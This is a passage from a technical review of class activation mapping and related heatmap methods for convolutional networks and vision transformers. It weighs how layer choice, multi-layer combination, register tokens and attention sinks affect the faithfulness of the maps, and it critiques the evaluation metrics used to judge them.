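| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
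| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

LayerCAM gained less than Grad-CAM++ on all three networks, which makes sense if its separate weights had already removed much of the noise.

The "before" figures come from the shallowest layer, where most of these methods perform worst. The table therefore shows that deep layers usually improve a shallow map. A user would need to know whether shallow layers improve the usual map from the last layer, and the table doesn't show this.

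Part of the gain may also come from multiplication shrinking the maps' values. Domeniconi and colleagues also tested replacing the product with the geometric mean, the $N$-th root of the product of $N$ maps. The product did better for four of the five methods. With LayerCAM, for example, it scored 0.74 and the geometric mean scored 0.70. They suggest that the product filters noise more effectively. But taking a root leaves the pixels in the same order, and ROAD depends only on that order, so ROAD must be the same for both and the difference can come only from coherency and complexity.

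This effect can be large. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which brightens its weaker areas, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 while ROAD stayed at 0.71. Separate ROAD scores for the refined maps would have shown how much of RefineCAM's improvement comes from better identifying which pixels matter most. The artificial shapes would have allowed a more direct test, since their relevant pixels are known, but Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM only on ImageNet.

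### Spreading heat over similar features

Cai and Abhayaratne designed Region-CAM for a different purpose, which is to outline whole objects so that the outlines can serve as training data for segmentation programs. The method uses gradients and feature maps separately. At each stage $l$, it adds up the positive derivatives of all channels and ignores the channels' values:

$$D_{c,l}(i,j)=\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\Big)$$

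Region-CAM sums these maps over several stages to make the first version of the heatmap. It then groups the positions of a feature grid into ten clusters with similar channel values and gives each position its cluster's average heat. It repeats this from deep layers to shallow ones.

Cai and Abhayaratne assume that positions in the same cluster should have the same importance. This is a reasonable assumption about objects but not about a network's decision. Suppose a dog's head has a heat of 9, an equally large part of its body has a heat of 1, and both are in the same cluster because their fur is similar. Averaging gives both a heat of 5. The map then covers more of the dog but no longer shows that the score was more sensitive to the head. The clusters also don't depend on the class.

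The next table shows the effects of the two steps separately. The first column of figures is mean intersection over union on PASCAL VOC with a 38-layer ResNet, and the second is top-one localisation accuracy on ImageNet with VGG-16, both in per cent.

| Heatmap | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 46.51 (CAM) | 43.6 (Grad-CAM) |
| Region-CAM, gradients only | 54.09 | 43.1 |
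| Region-CAM, after clustering | 60.12 | 51.7 |

With the ResNet, gradients from several stages account for more than half of the improvement over CAM. With VGG-16, these gradients do slightly worse than Grad-CAM at the last layer, and all of the improvement comes from clustering. Cai and Abhayaratne attribute the weaker result to VGG-16's max-pooling, which scatters the gradients. For VGG-16, the evidence favours the view that shallow layers mostly help to fill in and outline a region.

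The useful boundaries come mainly from the middle of the network, and the shallowest layer contributes little even to the outlines. Clusters from the first ResNet block alone gave 54.10%, compared with 54.09% without clustering, while clusters from the third block alone gave 56.74%. Adding the first block to the second, third and fourth raised the result only from 59.83% to 60.12%.

### Adding up every layer

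Faget and colleagues add the Grad-CAM maps from all 32 blocks of an EfficientNet-B4 from a system that guesses where a photograph was taken. In an aerial view of Paris, the Eiffel Tower stands out from block 22 onwards, while the last blocks highlight a wider area. The highest heat values also occur in blocks 22 to 29, so Faget and colleagues conclude that these blocks contribute more to the decision than the last one. They support the method with example pictures and don't measure faithfulness.

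Their conclusion doesn't follow, because the information from the earlier blocks reaches the output through the last block. In a network made of ReLUs, pooling and weighted sums, the HiResCAM values at any layer that all the information passes through add up to the class score, apart from the contribution of later biases, as at conv5_3 in VGG-16. This is only an approximation for EfficientNet, whose activation function is a smooth curve. The maps from different layers therefore divide up the same score in different ways, and adding them counts the same evidence repeatedly. A higher peak at block 22 may mean only that the evidence is concentrated in fewer cells there.

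FullGrad, an older method, avoids the repetition by adding the contributions of the input pixels to those of the constants (biases) in all the layers. In a ReLU network, if $x_p$ is an input value and $b_q$ a constant, then

$$S_c=\sum_p x_p\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_p}+\sum_q b_q\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_q}$$

holds exactly. Combining layers therefore needn't rule out an exact split of the score. But the split is between pixels and constants, and any later scaling or clipping for display destroys it. LayerCAM, RefineCAM, Region-CAM and Combi-CAM have no such formula.

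*Winsor-CAM* (2025) also uses Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer, but weights them. It computes an importance score for each layer from the layer's channel weights and reduces any score above the $p$-th percentile to that percentile, a procedure called Winsorisation. It then adds the maps, weighted by the resulting scores. For example, if four layers have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the percentile value is 3, the last layer's share of the total weight falls from 63% to 33%. Users can set $p$ low to emphasise edges and textures, or high to emphasise whole objects.

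The paper reports an intersection over union of 46.8% for Winsor-CAM and 39.0% for Grad-CAM, using a DenseNet-121 on part of PASCAL VOC. It also reports better scores for Winsor-CAM on two tests of faithfulness. The insertion test restores the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers. Winsor-CAM scored 0.656 and Grad-CAM scored 0.623. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first, so a lower score is better. Winsor-CAM scored 0.197 and Grad-CAM scored 0.242.

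These results don't clearly show that earlier layers add real evidence, because the researchers chose the best $p$ separately for every image and every measure, while Grad-CAM had only one map per image. The best of several maps will usually beat a single map even if the variations between them are random, and choosing $p$ by overlap requires knowing the object's outline in advance. The paper describes the results as an upper bound. It also reports that with one fixed $p$ for all images, even the worst setting beat FullGrad on every measure, but a fairer way to test the choice of layer would be to compare against Grad-CAM at its best layer for each image.

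Winsor-CAM's weights also depend on the scale of each layer's values, which can change without affecting the network's output. Suppose we multiply one layer's filters and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the class scores stay the same. The layer's own Grad-CAM map also stays the same, since the layer's values are ten times larger and its derivatives ten times smaller. But its importance score depends only on the derivatives, so the score falls to a tenth and the combined heatmap can change. Region-CAM's sums of derivatives have the same weakness.

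### Testing whether the detail is evidence

Cai and Abhayaratne tried to test faithfulness by covering every pixel whose heat exceeded 85% of the maximum. The top-one accuracy of VGG-16 fell from 70.0% to 68.5% with LayerCAM, to 62.5% with Grad-CAM and to 57.2% with Region-CAM. They take Region-CAM's larger drop as a sign that it finds the most important regions more accurately.

But the methods didn't cover equal areas. Region-CAM gives whole clusters the same heat, so large areas can exceed the threshold together, while LayerCAM's brightest points are few and scattered. A uniform heatmap would cover the whole photograph and get the best possible result. ROAD avoids this by removing the same share of pixels for every method.

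Removing equal areas still can't fully separate evidence from edges. A heatmap that follows a dog's outline includes fewer background pixels and may score better for that reason alone. A useful control would multiply the last layer's map by an edge map computed from the photograph without a neural network. If that scored as well as RefineCAM, the shallow layers would have added nothing specific to the network. Neither Domeniconi and colleagues nor Cai and Abhayaratne report such a control.

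Another option is a sanity check, which *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes as testing whether an explanation changes when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. Any fine detail that remained would have to come from the photograph or the network's architecture. The review also warns that high-resolution methods can amplify noise if they are not class-specific enough.

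Each combination needs settings that a single-layer heatmap doesn't, such as which layers to include and how to scale them. Region-CAM's result on PASCAL VOC varied with the number of clusters, from 58.29% with 5 to 60.12% with 10 and 58.20% with 25. Tuning such settings by overlap with annotated objects has the same risk as choosing a layer that way. Some combinations are also slow. RefineCAM with Score-CAM needs a forward pass for every channel of every included layer, while Winsor-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass.

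A simpler alternative is to show the maps from two or three layers side by side, so the viewer can see which layer each detail came from. The colours then need a common scale or separate labels. In the Paris example, Faget and colleagues point out that red marks the maximum of each map, which is much smaller at block 30 than at block 22.

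## Choosing a layer in vision transformers

Combining layers makes sense in a convolutional network because its deepest grid is also its coarsest. A plain vision transformer, the other main kind of image classifier, keeps the same grid at every depth, so its deeper layers gain semantics without losing resolution. However, the values at a grid position may stop describing that part of the photograph.

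### Patches, tokens and the class token

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its token. With 16-pixel patches, a 224×224 photograph gives a 14×14 grid of 196 tokens, the same size as the grid of conv5_3 in VGG-16. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step lets every token take in information from all the others. If $u_m$ is token $m$ after normalisation and $V$ a matrix of trained weights, token $n$ receives

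$$o_n=\sum_m a_{nm}\,Vu_m,\qquad \sum_m a_{nm}=1$$

where the attention weight $a_{nm}$ depends on the contents of both tokens. The block adds $o_n$ to token $n$, puts each token separately through a small fully connected network, and adds that result as well. Many transformers also have a class token, which has no patch of its own but goes through the same blocks. The classifier computes the class scores from its final value alone. According to *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025), people usually assume that the class token picks out features from the most relevant patches.

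Step 1 of the argument for the last convolutional layer, that deeper layers represent higher-level concepts, doesn't depend on convolution and could also hold in vision transformers. Step 3 needs rewording, because the fully connected networks inside the blocks handle one token at a time and leave the grid intact, but the class token has no grid, since it is a single list of numbers for the whole photograph. Step 4 would become much easier to defend, because going deeper no longer loses any resolution.

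Step 2 is the weak point. A 3×3 filter can only reach neighbouring positions, but attention can bring information from any patch to any token in the very first block. Attention doesn't even need to know which patches are neighbours. If $X$ is the list of tokens, $f$ a block and $P$ a reordering, then

$$f(PX)=P\,f(X)$$

so shuffled tokens give the same results in shuffled order. The network knows about position only because its designers add position information to the tokens at the start or, in some newer models, to the attention weights. A token stays tied to its patch mainly because each block adds to the token instead of replacing it.

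### Why the last block can give a blank heatmap

Taking the deepest grid literally leads to a trap. Let $z_0$ be the class token leaving the last block and $z_1$ to $z_N$ the patch tokens. The score for class $c$ is

$$S_c=b_c+w_c\cdot\mathrm{LN}(z_0)$$

where LN is a normalisation step that works on one token at a time. The patch tokens don't appear in this formula, so

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_n}=0\quad\text{for } n=1,\dots,N$$

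Grad-CAM averages these derivatives to get its channel weights, so all the weights are zero and the heatmap is blank for every photograph and every class. Replacing all 196 patch tokens at this point with random numbers would not change the score.

Grad-CAM therefore has to read the tokens before the last attention step, where they can still reach the class token. Let $a_m$ be the class token's attention weight for patch $m$, and $g$ the gradient of the class score with respect to what the class token receives. With one set of attention weights, treated as constants, the derivative for patch $m$ is $a_mV^{T}g$. HiResCAM, which keeps a separate derivative for every position, and Grad-CAM, which averages them, then give

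$$H(m)=a_m\,(g\cdot Vu_m),\qquad L(m)=\bar a\,(g\cdot Vu_m)$$

before the ReLU, where $\bar a$ is the average attention weight over the patches. Grad-CAM has lost the information about which patches the class token attended to. For example, suppose that two patches have the same content, with $g\cdot Vu_m=2$, and attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. HiResCAM gives them 1.8 and 0.2, but Grad-CAM gives both a value of 1. Grad-CAM makes the same error in VGG-16. (The full derivative has another term, because changing a token also changes the attention weights, so HiResCAM doesn't split the score exactly here either.)

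In some transformers, the patch tokens from the last block do affect the output. If a network averages these tokens after normalisation and applies one linear layer, Grad-CAM on the normalised tokens splits the class score exactly among the patches, as it does among positions in ResNet-50. The patch tokens also affect the output if a final attention step pools them into a single vector.

Another way to get a non-blank map is to include the class token when averaging the gradients. *LeGrad* (2024), which compares heatmap methods for transformers, tried Grad-CAM with and without it on a network called ViT-B and found slightly better scores with it. Its reason for including the class token is that the output depends on it. But at the output of the last block, the channel weights would then come from the class token alone:

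$$\alpha=\frac{1}{N+1}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_0}$$

Multiplying the patch tokens by the classifier's weights shows which of them resemble a class token that would score highly. The resulting map might locate a dog well, but none of the highlighted tokens affects the score.

*Attention Guided CAM* (2024) uses the attention weights as feature maps and combines them with gradients traced back through the blocks. It drops the class token's entry, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image, and arranges the rest as a grid. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of such adaptations, lists several other places in a transformer to take feature maps from, including the attention outputs and the activations of the small fully connected networks. "Grad-CAM at the last layer" is therefore even more ambiguous for a transformer than for VGG-16, and some of the places it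 could refer to give a blank map.

### How well a token keeps its place

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested whether the tokens of the final block still match their own patches. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of values by how similar they make each pair of images look. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between images according to one token, and $L$ the table according to the pixels of one input patch. After centring both tables,

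$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|L\|}$$

where $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means that the two tables agree up to scale. The researchers drew 10,240 images for each measurement and averaged 20 repeats.

In transformers with a class token, most tokens in the final block were most similar to the patch at their own location, though tokens at the edge of the image were also similar to other edge patches. Cells in the last grid of a ResNet-50 were about equally similar to patches across a wide area of the image. Its earlier layers were more localised, but still less so than the transformers. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer with average pooling instead of a class token, its tokens were clearly less localised. So part of the difference comes from how the network computes its score, rather than from attention or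 convolution.

A second test supports this. Raghu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens, using ten images per ImageNet class. Classifiers trained on a single patch token from the late layers did poorly in the class-token network. In the average-pooling network they did well, and were about as accurate as classifiers that used all the tokens pooled. Average pooling seems to push every token towards describing the whole image.

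Average pooling and a class token each have a drawback for heatmaps. With average pooling, Grad-CAM can split the score exactly among the last tokens, but those tokens are less closely tied to their patches. The last patch tokens are well localised in a model with a class token, but the score does not depend on them.

The skip connections in each block, which add a step's input to its output, appear to preserve location. In the second half of the class-token network, what a block passed on unchanged from a patch token was large compared with what it added. The attention steps alone drew on the whole image. When the researchers trained networks without skip connections in one middle block, performance dropped by 4% and the layers before that block had little in common with the layers after it.

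*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) disagrees about the last layer. In its tests, single patch tokens from that layer classified 75.75% of validation images correctly on average, and the best patch position reached 80.16%. It concludes that the last layer mixes the tokens until they hold roughly the same information, much like average pooling. The two papers use different tests and possibly different networks, which may explain the disagreement. Both could also be right, since a token can hold both the class of the photograph and the details of its own patch. If the last layer does mix the tokens, that is another reason to read the network just before it.

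Neither test is direct evidence about heatmaps. A token may match its own pixels only because it contains their colour, while the information in it that affects the class score came from the other side of the photograph.

### Background tokens that hold global information

In some large transformers, a few tokens lose most of their connection to their patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes such tokens in DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. They mostly sat in uniform background areas, and their norm (the square root of the sum of a token's squared values) was roughly ten times the usual. Of the six model sizes compared, only the three largest had them. In the 40-layer version, 2.37% of the patch tokens had a norm above 150, while most stayed below 100. At that rate, a 224-pixel photograph, which DINOv2 splits into 256 patches,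 would have about six of these tokens. In this network, they began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training.

To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict a token's position, the pixels of its patch, and the class of the whole photograph:

| Test | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
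| Position, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Position, average distance from the true one | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class, accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft, accuracy (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car, accuracy (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The difference is small for ImageNet but very large for aircraft and cars. A token from an empty patch of sky evidently contains enough information to identify the aircraft elsewhere in the photograph. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network detects patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

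A heatmap would put this information in the wrong place. If the class token attends to the sky token, a bright spot in the sky correctly shows which token mattered, but the evidence came from the aircraft. Zhang and Günther found similarly misplaced cells in deep convolutional networks. The token's size makes the error more visible because Grad-CAM multiplies a token's values by the channel weights, so a token ten times as large can get ten times the heat. Using the tokens after a normalisation step reduces the difference in size but doesn't move the information.

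The researchers added a few extra tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any image patch and which the classifier discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but they used four. DINOv2's score for segmentation, which labels every pixel, rose from 46.6% to 47.9%. LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing tokens, also improved with DINOv2, and its success rate on one photograph collection rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, a network trained on images with captions, LOST's success rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

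Adding trained registers requires retraining the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and creates registers in an already trained network, with results comparable to those of trained registers. This is more useful for someone who has to explain an existing classifier, as long as the changed network still gives the same answers.

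A cleaner heatmap may be no more complete. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* warns that the class token may attend mainly to the registers. The attention map over the patches then looks tidy but explains little of the output. A Grad-CAM map also omits whatever reaches the score through a register, because registers have no position on the map.

### Where the best spatial features lie

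In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer transformer to match images and videos with their captions. It is an image encoder, a network that supplies features for other programs. They then tested the patch tokens from each layer of this and other well-known encoders, without changing the networks. The table gives results from two of the tests. Tracking follows objects through a video by comparing tokens directly, with no further training, so it depends heavily on each token representing what is at its own position in the frame. Segmentation uses a trained linear layer to name what each patch shows.

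| Encoder | Tracking, best layer | Tracking, last layer | Segmentation, best layer | Segmentation, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 39.4 (17 of 24) | 37.1 | 39.4 (19 of 24) | 38.3 |
| AIMv2-3B | 54.7 (13 of 24) | 29.3 | 41.6 (20 of 24) | 31.9 |
| SigLIP2-so | 51.4 (15 of 27) | 45.3 | 44.0 (24 of 27) | 42.9 |
| DINOv2-g | 58.5 (40 of 40) | 58.5 | 48.7 (37 of 40) | 48.4 |
| Perception Encoder, core | 56.8 (32 of 50) | 42.8 | 41.5 (44 of 50) | 38.6 |
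| Perception Encoder, spatial | 61.5 (50 of 50) | 61.5 | 49.3 (49 of 50) | 48.9 |

In all nine encoders that Bolya and colleagues compared, the best layer for segmentation was in roughly the last fifth of the network. This fits step 1, since naming what a patch shows requires semantic features. The best layer for tracking varied much more, from about halfway through AIMv2 to the end of DINOv2-g.

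The core network's attention weights may explain why its tracking peaked at layer 32. Up to that layer, tokens attended mostly to their surroundings. From layer 33 on, every token attended to a few background tokens, much like those in DINOv2. The global information in those tokens harms tasks that need each token to describe its own location, but not all tasks, since segmentation and depth estimation kept improving for several more layers.

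The spatial version in the last row shows that training can change which layer is best. Bolya and colleagues trained the network's last layer both to imitate layer 41 and to group patches as a separate program that outlines objects does. Afterwards, tracking was best at layer 50. Both versions have the same basic design, so the number of layers doesn't determine which one is best.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports a milder pattern in a 40-block, 6.7-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2. Classification and segmentation improved steadily with depth. Performance on depth estimation, tracking and matching points between views of an object peaked around layer 32. The last layer was only slightly worse on these tasks, and the paper calls it a good default. It also warns that a few channels take on extremely large values in every image, so features from earlier layers may need rescaling. In a heatmap, such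 channels could dominate the others unless their weights are correspondingly small.

The good result at the last layer took deliberate effort. During long training, classification kept improving while segmentation declined after about 200,000 steps, and patch tokens became more similar to the class token. The network already had registers, so high-norm tokens weren't the cause. The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier version of itself. If the rows of $X_S$ are the current patch tokens and those of $X_G$ the earlier ones, all scaled to length 1, training also minimises

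$$\|X_SX_S^{T}-X_GX_G^{T}\|^2$$

Each entry in these products is the similarity between two patches. The tokens may change as long as the pattern of similarities stays the same. Performance on tasks that need a result for every patch improved within 10,000 steps.

Gram anchoring preserves similarities between patches within an image, but this doesn't guarantee that a token describes its own patch. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that it doesn't directly preserve each patch's appearance or its match with the same spot in another view. In the paper's experiments with one form of Gram anchoring, a medium-sized transformer got much better at matching spots between views, while a larger one mainly got better at preserving appearance in its deep layers.

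All layers have the same grid, so combining them adds no resolution either. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) describes the common practice of taking four evenly spaced layers, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 of a 12-layer transformer, to imitate the shrinking grids of a convolutional network. It questions whether even spacing is best for estimating scene depth.

### Choosing layers without labels

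Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, pass the image tokens to a language model with many layers. In *Bits, Not Boxes*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the layers whose attention points to the object in the question, without using annotated boxes. Plain attention is a poor guide because some tokens, called attention sinks, draw attention whatever the question is. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average attention peaked at the top-left image token for 89% of questions. The peak fell on the right object for only 9.7% of questions, compared with 19.3% for a randomly chosen token.

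Their method, WhereBits, runs the model once with the question and once with a request for a general description. Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights. For one head, let $m$ be the share of attention that goes to the image under the question, $P(n)$ the part of this share that goes to image token $n$, and $Q(n)$ the corresponding part under the general request. The head's score is

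$$B=m\sum_n P(n)\log_2\frac{P(n)}{Q(n)}$$

Suppose the general request spreads attention evenly over four tokens, and the question concentrates it evenly on two of them. The sum is 1 bit, so if 40% of the head's attention is on the image, the head scores 0.4 bits. A head scores zero if the question increases its attention to the image but doesn't change how that attention is distributed.

Fu and colleagues subtract the score that the same two prompts produce on a plain grey image, set negative results to zero, add up the heads in each layer, and average over a set of questions. If the result for layer $l$ is $\bar B_l$, the layer's weight in the final map is

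$$\pi_l=\frac{\bar B_l^{\,4}}{\sum_j\bar B_j^{\,4}}$$

so a layer with twice the score gets 16 times the weight. The map itself adds up $\log_2(P(n)/Q(n))$ over heads and layers, using these weights. If a sink raises a token's attention by the same factor under both prompts, the factor cancels and can't change the order of the tokens within a head.

The main experiments used six models from four families, and the researchers kept two Janus-Pro models aside for a later test. The table gives the share of questions for which the brightest token lay on the object. COCO and RefCOCO contain everyday photographs, while V\* has very small targets. ViCrop is an earlier method that also compares two prompts.

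| Method | COCO | RefCOCO | V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhereBits | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.210 |
| ViCrop, layer chosen with annotated boxes | 0.731 | 0.657 | 0.243 |
| ViCrop, all layers | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.204 |
| Average attention | 0.221 | 0.184 | 0.002 |
| Random token | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.013 |

On the two collections of everyday photographs, WhereBits performs about as well as the layer chosen with bounding boxes. Much of this comes from its choice of layers, since giving all layers equal weight lowered its accuracy by 0.068 on COCO and 0.097 on RefCOCO. The researchers used labelled COCO images to choose settings such as the exponent 4, so WhereBits is label-free only in its use on a new model. On the two Janus-Pro models, WhereBits was better than the layer chosen with boxes at ranking the object's tokens above the others in five of six comparisons.

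The maps can also be used to choose where a model zooms in. Showing five models an enlarged crop raised their average accuracy on V\* from 44.2% to 50.2% with forced choice, where they had to pick one of the offered answers. When they answered freely, the gain was only 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 5.3. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 16 points with forced choice, and InternVL3-1B gained nothing.

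The selection can fail, as it did with InternVL3-1B, which locates objects in two separate ranges of layers. The scores are higher in the later range, but on COCO the layers there hit the object for only 45% to 49% of questions, compared with 58% for layer 14. A layer can therefore respond strongly to the question without pointing to the right place. Ten questions were enough to compute the scores, but taking them from V\* instead of COCO lowered the COCO accuracy of another model, SmolVLM-500M, from 0.718 to 0.455.

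Attention maps also leave out the effect of a token's content. In the formula for HiResCAM, a token's contribution is its attention weight $a_m$ times that effect, $g\cdot Vu_m$, but WhereBits uses only attention. Fu and colleagues tested faithfulness with the deletion and insertion tests. WhereBits came first on COCO, but on TextVQA, where the questions are about text in photographs, four other methods did better, including average attention, which rarely found the object on COCO.
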